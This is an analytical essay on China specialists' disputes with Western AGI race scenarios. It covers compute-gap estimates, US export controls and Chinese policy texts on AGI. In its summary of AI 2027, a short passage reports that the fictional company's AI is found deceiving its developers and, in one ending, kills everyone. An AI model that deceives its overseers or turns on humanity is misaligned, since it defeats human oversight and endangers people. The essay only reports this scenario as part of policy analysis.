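# China specialists' objections to the compute gap in Western AGI scenarios

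## The scenarios, their argument about chips, and who disputes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Since 2024, several widely read American scenarios have described a race between the United States and China to build it, and in most of them the American advantage in advanced computer chips is a major factor in the outcome. Analysts who specialise in Chinese politics and technology dispute this reasoning. Some doubt that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI at all, and others think Chinese companies can do more with fewer chips than the scenarios assume.

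In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, defined AGI as systems capable of basically anything that humans can do, at least in cognitive tasks. His fellow guest David Edelman, a former White House official, thought one could argue that a form of AGI already exists. The scenario authors have something stronger in mind. They expect AI systems to take over AI research itself, so that each generation helps build a better one. They call a very fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion, and its product superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts.

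Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over text and other data. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes further arithmetic. Compute is the capacity to do all this. It comes from accelerators, which are chips for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and, in China, Huawei's Ascend series. Almost all advanced chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China's SMIC has no EUV machines, but it can produce chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, the one to which Nvidia's older A100 belongs (smaller numbers mean newer processes).

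In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced accelerators and the equipment for making them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, traces the history of these export controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review. Officials later changed the performance thresholds, added many more Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and brought in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes. The rules cover the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in a third country.

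The scenarios and the controls come from the same ideas about AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key officials in the Biden administration became concerned that AGI was close, and the belief spread in Washington policy circles that it would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Disputing the scenarios therefore also means disputing the controls, which are already in force.

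### Three scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released the book-length *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. According to Lawfare's summary, he expected AI able to do complex knowledge work at or above human level as soon as 2027. In his chapter on China, *The free world must prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological edge the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours. If the intelligence explosion went fast, he thought a lead of a few months might be enough. Chinese models at the time matched only the second tier of American labs, but Aschenbrenner told readers to plan for an all-out Chinese effort once the Communist Party saw software engineers automated and trillion-dollar data centres being built. He also wanted a long lead for safety, since a lead of two years, unlike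 one of two months, would let a country stop for six months over a technical danger.

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story told in dated instalments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors, among them the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads an invented Chinese one, DeepCent. In the mid-2026 instalment, "China Wakes Up", China's General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, commits himself to AI and starts to nationalise the country's research. Over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent. A "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives more than 80% of new chips, and the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute. DeepCent still trails by about six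 months, so in early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model, the learned numbers that make up the system. With China close behind, OpenBrain finds signs that its own AI is deceiving it and has to choose between slowing down and pressing on. In the ending where it presses on, the AI kills everyone. The authors considered their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thought the changes they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

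Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the third scenario, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. It is the most openly political of the three. It describes two versions of the year 2028 and attributes the difference to decisions in Washington. In one, officials have stopped chip smuggling, closed off Chinese access to data centres abroad and curbed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. In the other, these practices continue or the controls loosen, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Anthropic put the American lead at the time of writing at "at least several months". It attributed Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier to their world-class talent, evasion of the controls and large-scale distillation.

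### Four premises

Stripped of their plots, the scenarios contain an argument of roughly this form:

1. Beijing wants AGI and will race for it, in the sense of paying real costs to get there before the United States.
2. Compute is the deciding input. Talent and better algorithms matter too, but researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a country with more compute also tends to find the better algorithms.
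3. China cannot make enough advanced chips in time.
4. The decisive period is the next few years.

Therefore the compute gap, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, decides who leads.

The fullest defence of the middle two premises is a later post by the AI Futures Project, replying to readers who thought *AI 2027* had underrated China. "In the end, it all comes down to compute," the authors wrote, and they estimated that the United States had five times as much as China. On talent, they used their own model of automated research. When they made the pool of researchers a thousand times larger, with every new member as good as the best humans alive, and held compute constant, progress was only 25 times faster. By that measure, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference. On chips, they expected China to complete its own supply chain in 2030 at the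 earliest, and five to ten years after that if Washington enforced the controls strictly. The talent result depends on the model's assumptions about how tightly compute limits research, which is the point in dispute, so it illustrates the second premise more than it proves it.

The effect on the argument depends on which premise fails. If Chinese factories catch up sooner than expected, the gap closes and the American lead loses its main support. If clever engineering can stand in for chips, the gap stays as wide but matters less. If the fourth premise is wrong and the intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s, the AI Futures Project itself concedes that China will be in a strong position. If the first premise is wrong and Beijing is not racing, the United States may well stay ahead, but partly because of what the two governments want, so chip counts would explain less of its lead. A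 weaker version of this first premise may also be enough for some purposes. Anthropic's worry requires only that some Chinese companies build models near the frontier and that the party-state can take control of them.

Aschenbrenner, one of the scenario authors, rejects the third of the four. In Situational Awareness he wrote that "7nm is enough" for very good AI chips, and he judged Huawei's Ascend 910B to be only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States possesses. In his view, America's protection was its algorithms, which were worth perhaps as much as a data centre ten or even a hundred times larger, but the labs guarded them so badly that China could steal them. The charge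 that Western scenarios are complacent about Chinese chips therefore fits the AI Futures Project and Anthropic, but not Aschenbrenner, who did most to popularise the genre.

The AI Futures Project departs from the simple argument in another way, by giving more weight to the compute inside a single project than to national totals. It acknowledged that China could offset much of its disadvantage by pooling its scattered chips in one project. The group's main fear is an AI that pursues its own goals, and its members wrote that they would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on rules.

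Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It grants that China could win enough on adoption and distribution to outweigh weaker models, which is a concession to the China specialists, several of whom think adoption is the contest that matters. But in the same paper Anthropic calls the competition "in large part a race for compute" and presents 2026 as the year in which America can break away. On both points, its position is close to that of the other scenarios.

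### The specialists

China specialists raise two opposing kinds of objection, and the first is that the scenarios exaggerate Chinese ambition. Chan said on the podcast that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, uses "AGI-pilled" for people who think that AI will probably surpass humans in essentially every cognitive domain within years, and that this justifies very large investment now. Chan sees little of that conviction in Beijing, where officials want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he described Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly told Transformer that the Party asks what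 a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

The ChinaTalk article presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China is racing to AGI. It sides with the Skeptic, above all on government policy, but warns that the evidence reflected one moment and could change. It also points out that founders, officials and investors in China want different things. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab takes this further in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, published in the same newsletter. Qian writes that people should settle what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China before asking how AGI-pilled China is.

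Triolo, by contrast, argues in The Cairo Review that the scenarios underrate Chinese capability. He cites the AI company DeepSeek, and Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China, as signs of how hard it is to slow Chinese firms. He also thinks trying to slow them is dangerous, because if Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have. In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who has written with Triolo, questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting and decisive advantage.

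Jeffrey Ding doesn't fit neatly into either group. He teaches political science at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI, and wrote a book on how general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread through economies. His reply to Anthropic, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputes seven assumptions, beginning with the two-year timetable. He thinks the company overstates China's strength on one point. Anthropic fears that China would overtake America in adopting AI if its models were about as good, but Ding replies that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

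A critic can believe both that China wants AGI less than the scenarios suppose and that it could do more if it tried. The ChinaTalk Skeptic comes close to this position, saying that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but that they are scattered because no investor believes in AGI strongly enough to gather them. If that is right, part of the apparent chip shortage is a lack of conviction, which can change faster than a chip industry can. Aschenbrenner had already made the same point about Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. Critics who doubt China's interest in AGI may want looser export controls because they think the threat is mostly imaginary, while those who stress China's capacity may want them because they think the controls fail against a real threat.

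Some specialists agree with the scenarios on particular premises. Chan said on Brookings' podcast that the controls are working in the near term because they limit Chinese labs' compute and slow their progress, though they also push Beijing towards building its own chip industry. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls compute a "real constraint" with "real workarounds".

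The clearest support for the premise about ambition comes from *Wuhan’s AI Development*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The paper identifies the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as an AGI developer. It also describes a project in Wuhan that supplements large models with "embodied" agents, which learn by acting in real surroundings, and reports plans to extend the approach nationwide. This supports the first premise but weakens the second, since a route to AGI that relies less on ever larger models might also need fewer of the chips that China lacks. An essay in American Affairs takes a middle position, arguing that Beijing undoubtedly wants to lead in AI but that China measures success by other standards.

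### Interests

Many of the people in this dispute have something to gain from it. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers, partly on price. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that American companies privately admit to running Chinese models, uneasily, because they cost 5% as much as American ones. The measures Anthropic recommends would hamper its Chinese rivals. Triolo recalls that Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could cause safety catastrophes. Anthropic now argues that the danger comes from a close race, in which labs under pressure skip precautions, and that a long American lead would reduce it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after his essay appeared. Transformer reported that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which he had said the country must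 build.

Some opponents of the chip controls also have financial interests. Nvidia, which profits when it can sell to China, has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Graylin discloses that he spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, which gives him both knowledge of the country and a reason to dislike the rupture. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded work at CSET, whose former staff helped design the controls. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the attack on the race story and disclosed the connection. Ding was surprised that Anthropic's paper had provoked so little debate. He wrote in ChinAI that many of the people best placed to criticise it either hope to work for the company or already work there, as several former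 Biden officials who shaped AI policy do.

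## What the compute gap measures

Published estimates of the American lead over China in compute run from about 3 to 1 to more than 30 to 1. The people who produce them disagree on some facts, such as how many chips smugglers have moved, but most of the spread arises because they count different things. Four quantities go by the name of the compute gap:

- National stock: the AI chips that a country's companies own, or that sit on its territory.
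- Largest project: the compute that a single developer or national programme can use for its own work.
- Yearly production: the compute that a country's chip companies turn out in a year. For American companies, this mostly means chips that they design and TSMC makes in Taiwan.
- Reachable compute: everything a country's developers can use, including smuggled chips and chips they rent in data centres abroad.

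The largest project matters most for predicting who will train the best model. Yearly production would matter most if the United States stopped both sales and smuggling, because China would then have to rely on what its own factories make. Reachable compute is the best guide to what Chinese labs can use today.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the unit. Most recent estimates use H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

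The H100-equivalent is a better measure of capacity for training than for inference. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for China to comply with the export controls, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and Aqib Zakaria writes in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that it is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model. Ratios in H100-equivalents may therefore overstate China's disadvantage in serving users. They may also understate its disadvantage in training, since nobody outside China has established how close Huawei's chips come to their rated speed.

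### How AI 2027 gets from five to one to two to one

The AI Futures Project's five-to-one ratio compares the American and Chinese stocks of advanced AI chips. The project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15%, and all other countries together 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production.

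Two inputs support that forecast. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the controls raised the price they paid for compute by about 60%. The group did not multiply the two, but together they imply that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones (4 × 1.6). That is slightly above five to one, so on these inputs the gap should have widened a little.

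The AI Futures Project puts China only three to six months behind, despite a five-to-one American lead in compute, because it expects China to concentrate its chips in one project. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and did not use all of it for AI, OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts gathering its chips in 2026 and builds a national project with 10% of world compute, two-thirds of China's total. American chips stay divided among companies, and the leading company has 15–20% of world compute, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

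The compute gap between the leading projects equals the national gap multiplied by the share of American chips that the leading American project uses, divided by the share of Chinese chips that the leading Chinese project uses. In the AI Futures Project's case, these shares are 20–27% and 67%, so the five-to-one national gap shrinks to less than half that size between the projects. The table shows the gap under different assumptions. The project shares in the first and last rows are the AI Futures Project's. The other project shares, and all the ratios, are calculated from its national totals.

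| Case | Leading Chinese project, share of world compute | Leading American project, share of world compute | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| China pools two-thirds of its stock | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 to 1 |
| China pools half | 7.5% | 15–20% | 2–2.7 to 1 |
| China pools a third | 5% | 15–20% | 3–4 to 1 |
| Both countries pool two-thirds | 10% | 50% | 5 to 1 |
| Nobody pools (DeepSeek against OpenAI) | about 1% | 5–10% | 5–10 to 1 |

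The second row is close to the position of the DeepCent collective in AI 2027 before it has finished growing.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If compute grows at a constant percentage rate, a lead of 1.5–2 to 1 corresponds to roughly two to seven months, which fits the three to six months in the AI Futures Project's forecast. The lag becomes six to fourteen months if China pools only a third of its stock, and between eight months and two years if it pools none. Neither Alexander nor the AI Futures Project published this calculation, and it ignores everything except compute, including the thefts of secrets and model weights that help China in the scenario. It still indicates how much pooling shortens China's lag in AI 2027.

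Critics of AI 2027 who think Beijing is not racing have little reason to expect it to take chips from competing companies and give them to one project. Without that pooling, the American lead is larger than the one in the scenario, so their view suggests a wider compute gap than AI 2027 does.

The AI Futures Project assumed that Washington would keep enforcing export controls badly, that China would centralise almost all its compute and be nearly done by 2027, and that America would centralise hardly any. It called these assumptions conservative because relaxing any of them would widen the American lead. Only its assumption about the leading American company's share of compute could overstate that lead. If American companies divided their chips more evenly than the group expected, the leading company would have less of an advantage over a pooled Chinese project.

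Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), agrees that concentration matters more than national totals, but he thinks in terms of a threshold. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, he compares compute to nuclear deterrence, which requires enough weapons rather than parity. The largest American training cluster he considered was xAI's in Memphis, with about 100,000 GPUs. He judged that China could already match that, and could probably keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000–500,000 chips and beyond. But if the trend continued, a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, and a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would no longer be enough.

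Harithas thinks the same ratio can matter little in one year and a great deal a few years later. But the threshold covers only the final training run, and labs also need compute to serve customers and run experiments. The AI Futures Project discounts Chinese talent partly because researchers short of compute cannot test their ideas.

### Three, ten, eleven and thirty-one to one

CSIS also published the lowest of the well-known national ratios. Using data from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, or about 3 to 1. (One heading in the paper gives 4.8 million for China, but the components add up to 4.6 million.) He counted chips regardless of their power, and noted that the gap in actual compute would be larger because American chips are better. About 1.9 million of the Chinese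 chips were H20s and B20s. If all of those were H20s, they would equal about 285,000 H100s by ChinaTalk's conversion. Harithas left out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Counting them would shift the ratio in China's favour. His ratio is therefore not evidence against the AI Futures Project's 5 to 1, which measures something else.

Alexander's own 2025 figure is 10 to 1. He describes it as the simplest measure, the total computing operations available to each side, so it covers all the chips in each country, weighted by performance. The ratio is twice the one in the AI Futures Project's post, although he helped write the scenario that the post defends. He also wrote that America's lead was growing daily, because its advantage is larger in the chips added each year than in the total stock.

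He took his figures for the flows from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that modelled how much compute each country would gain in 2026. With no American chip exports to China and no smuggling, the institute estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much as China. According to Astral Codex Ten, smuggling at the usual rate would reduce this to 10 to 1. If Washington approved sales of Nvidia's B30A, the ratio would fall below 4 to 1, and if it also let every other American company sell comparable chips, China could gain 1.1 times as much as the United States. American export policy therefore changes the outcome more than any dispute about Chinese factories does.

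Flows change stocks quickly in this industry. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. Take a national gap of 5 to 1 and let the two countries' combined stock triple:

- If they divide the new chips 31 to 1, the gap at the end of the year is about 12 to 1.
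- At 10 to 1, it is between 7 and 8 to 1.
- At 4 to 1, it shrinks to just over 4 to 1.

These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how two careful people could have given ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 without contradicting each other, if they gave them at different dates or made different assumptions about smuggling.

In *2028*, Anthropic wrote that America would have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions on Chinese access. Anthropic attributes this figure to "one study", which it does not name, and does not say what year the ratio applies to or whether it covers all chips or only new ones. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 10 to 1 is similar, but it describes compute gained in 2026 with smuggling still going on, while Anthropic's assumes that Washington has shut smuggling routes. Because its origin is unclear, the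 11 to 1 ratio is best read as a projection of what tighter controls might achieve, not a measurement of the gap in 2026.

### The estimates of 2026

The newest national estimate, from October 2026, is on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz used customs records and data on Chinese production to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022. They found that 72% of the compute ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about 7 to 1.

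Epoch AI's April count of who owns AI compute makes the gap look twice as wide. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%. The count omits smuggled chips and includes no Chinese chipmaker except Huawei.

Zakaria tried to add up all the compute that Chinese developers can reach. His median estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of Epoch's world total of 20 million. His colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and arrived at nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims the result is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

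The three estimates seem to differ mainly in what they count. Epoch puts the share of compute that Chinese companies own at 5%. Smuggled chips add about 3 percentage points, based on the median of 660,000 H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and China's smaller chipmakers add about one more on Zakaria's figures. This brings the total close to October's 10%, assuming that customs records catch most of the smuggled chips. Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, about a million H100-equivalents by Zakaria's uncertain estimate, adds another 5 points, which brings the total to his 14%. None of the sources contains this sum, and every item in it has wide error bars.

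Offshore compute is the hardest to assign to one country. When ByteDance rents chips from Oracle in Malaysia, an American company owns them and a Chinese company uses them, so the two countries' shares overlap and a simple ratio is misleading. Zakaria doubted that Chinese labs could use such chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. However, Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. If that is correct, estimates that count only chips inside China understate the compute available to Chinese labs.

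The AI Futures Project's forecast of stable shares is roughly holding for the United States, which has 72% in October 2026 against a forecast of 75%. China has 10%, a third below the forecast 15%. Part of that difference may come from the starting estimate for 2024, since the two groups used different methods. A single series over time is a better test. China's share has declined in Epoch AI's ownership data, and Epoch found that the five big American companies' share of the world total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. China's share comes near 15% only if one includes the chips it rents abroad. The forecast thus seems to have overestimated China's share, which supports the project's conclusion. But the forecast runs until the end of 2027, and new exports could change the shares. In April, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

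Yearly production shows the largest gap of the four comparisons. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an Institute for Progress estimate that put Huawei at 1–2% of American output. China's national share of compute is much higher than these percentages because much of its compute still comes from American-designed chips.

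The remaining measure is the largest single project, and the American figure for it has become clearer. By You's estimate, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier. The 2025 total was 10–15% of the AI compute then in operation, and more than half of what Zakaria thinks all Chinese developers together could reach. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026 and the world's about threefold. That would raise OpenAI's share to 13–20% by the end of the year, in line with what the AI Futures Project predicted for the American leader.

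Nobody has published a comparable figure for a Chinese lab. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five American developers that the institute believes had the most compute in 2025–2026, and does not yet include Chinese ones. The figure of barely 1% for DeepSeek is more than a year old. Comparing data centres is a partial substitute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. But a developer can use several sites, so this comparison is weak evidence of how many chips a Chinese lab could bring together.

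With October's shares, pooling helps China less than it does in AI 2027. Pooling two-thirds of a 10% share would give China just under 7% of world compute. An American leader with 15–20% would have 2.2 to 3 times as much, which is a lead of about four to eleven months by Alexander's rule of thumb. To reach the 10% that China's national project has in the scenario, Beijing would have to pool every AI chip in the country.

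## Whether Beijing is aiming at AGI

Beijing is more likely to take chips from competing companies and pool them if it wants AGI and thinks AGI is near. People in China differ on both points. The party leadership around Xi Jinping sets priorities, ministries and local governments turn them into programmes and subsidies, and companies build most of the best models. Several company founders name AGI as their goal, and several local governments run programmes with AGI in the title. The party's leaders use the term rarely and in passing, and specialists disagree about what the leaders mean by it.

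### One term, two meanings

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), in which *tongyong* means "general" or "all-purpose" and the rest means "artificial intelligence". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three translations used in different contexts: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". English readers take the first to mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything. The last may mean only a system that handles many tasks, as ChatGPT already does.

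Chinese scholars have noticed the same ambiguity. Yan's article on the word "general" in the term, *论通用人工智能之"通"*, distinguishes AI that is not confined to one field from AI that resembles human intelligence. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of AGI"), Liu complains that technical writers have no consistent definition. Engineers, though, often use the term in the American sense. For example, *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" as the equivalent of the Chinese one.

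Officials also use *tongyong* in another phrase, where its meaning is clear. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told its units to plan "general large models" together with "industry-specific large models", and the Five-Year Plan of 2026 contains the same pair. In both, "general" means "not specialised". This makes the modest reading of 通用人工智能 natural, but doesn't settle what officials mean by it.

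### The official texts

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument that Beijing is serious about AGI. It starts in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in its national AI plan. The Chinese phrase does contain 通用人工智能, the term for AGI. Yet the same article later says that policy in 2017–18 stopped short of using the term by name, and Heide found that the 2017 plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems.

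The party leadership took up the term on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, at the 24-member Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy. In Heide's translation, the official summary says that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". It adds that China should build an innovation ecosystem and guard against risks. Some Chinese readers took this to mean AGI in the strong sense. Zheshang Securities' *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a broker's note on the meeting, explains the term as machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work. The broker recommended seven sectors to investors, among them smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly.

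The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate explains that Chinese party and state media usually follow a big announcement with clarifications. A couple of months after the meeting, an opinion piece in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, referred to the Politburo's sentence and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI. By the Skeptic's account, it described general-purpose AI as systems that can do multiple tasks and are still in their "early stages". The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) covers a People's Daily commentary from late June, possibly the same piece. The commentator expected AGI to become an important force in a new industrial revolution and to benefit office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting.

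According to Heide, the state-run Economic Daily quoted the Politburo and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This is stronger than the general-purpose reading, which requires neither autonomy nor creativity. The official press therefore did not agree on a definition in 2023, and the claim that party media had explained away the strong meaning is based on one newspaper.

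Later that year the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies and institutes to compete for a set of research tasks. The competition notice, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), names four fields: the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's Skeptic mocks the grouping of AGI with the other three, and cites the notice's target of data centres with "just 1,024 GPUs" by 2025 as proof of low ambition.

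The original wording is a little more ambitious than that. *通用人工智能揭榜挂帅任务榜单*, the list of AGI tasks attached to the call, asks for clusters of no fewer than 1,024 chips. But the drafters don't seem to have had anything much larger in mind, because they asked for more than 500 quadrillion operations per second from the whole cluster and at least 500 trillion from each new training chip. At that speed, 1,024 chips would deliver 512 quadrillion, just over the target. xAI's cluster in Memphis had about a hundred times as many chips.

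The other eleven tasks give a better idea of what the ministry meant by AGI. They cover chips, data sets, software for managing risks, models for language, speech, images and mixed media, and uses in factories, public services, science and information security. The ministry wanted Chinese language models to reach the world's advanced level by 2025, and mixed-media models to have a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). These goals were ambitious, but nothing in the programme requires a machine as capable as people. *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, which seems to be the follow-up call, drops AGI from its title and refers instead to the AI industry and "new-type industrialisation".

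Xi returned to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, after DeepSeek's success. The headline of Xinhua's official report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes an instruction to officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". In the *Forum* published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the report does not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Jamestown emphasises another phrase, Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In the Chinese text, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi ties that advantage to breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He also invokes the "new whole-nation system", the party's name for concentrating national resources on one task, and then names core technologies such as high-end chips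 and basic software as its targets.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, a plan for putting AI into science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Under the plan, AI is to drive a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and companies are to become "AI-native". Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". None of the phrases it quotes from the opinions contains 通用人工智能. They concern agents, foundation models for science and the sale of AI as a service. Jamestown may be right that such technologies lead towards AGI, but that is its own inference, and the State Council may not share it.

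The clearest national text is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026. One sentence, quoted in Chinese in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, encourages innovation in multimodal AI (models that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates its final clause as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a consultancy, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls it the first since the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023. Neither seems to count the 2017 phrase.

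Most specialists who commented on the clause consider it cautious. Schaefer thinks "explore" shows that Beijing is not convinced that ever larger models are the only route, and that it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the clause signals neither a near date nor confidence in any one approach. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and points out that it does not appear in the Government Work Report, which sets goals for the current year. She infers that officials consider it worth pursuing but not urgent. Triolo, in the same forum, translates the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", though he too puts "explore" in quotation marks.

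The clause on AGI is also only half a sentence long. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan (AI Safety in China counted 30), compared with six in the 2021 plan. The forum poster thought the brevity meant that the drafters did not understand AGI. Another user replied that a five-year plan usually affects the promotion of provincial leaders, so even half a sentence could direct resources to AGI in a way that earlier documents did not.

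### The case that AGI is not the goal

ChinaTalk's Skeptic wins the debate on policy because little in the official record points to urgency. The verdict is that there is "no clear evidence that senior policymakers believe in short AGI timelines". One of the Skeptic's better examples is an early 2025 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Premier Li Qiang, supposedly to discuss the coming Government Work Report. The report promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers, but nothing on AGI. The Skeptic concludes that if Liang had hoped to convert the premier, he did not succeed.

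The Skeptic also points to regulation. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public, which suggests a government willing to give up speed for control. The Believer answers that Chinese scientists who warn of extinction risks from AGI must think AGI is possible. But these scientists' fears are weak evidence of the Politburo's plans, and a government could take the warnings seriously and still see no reason to hurry.

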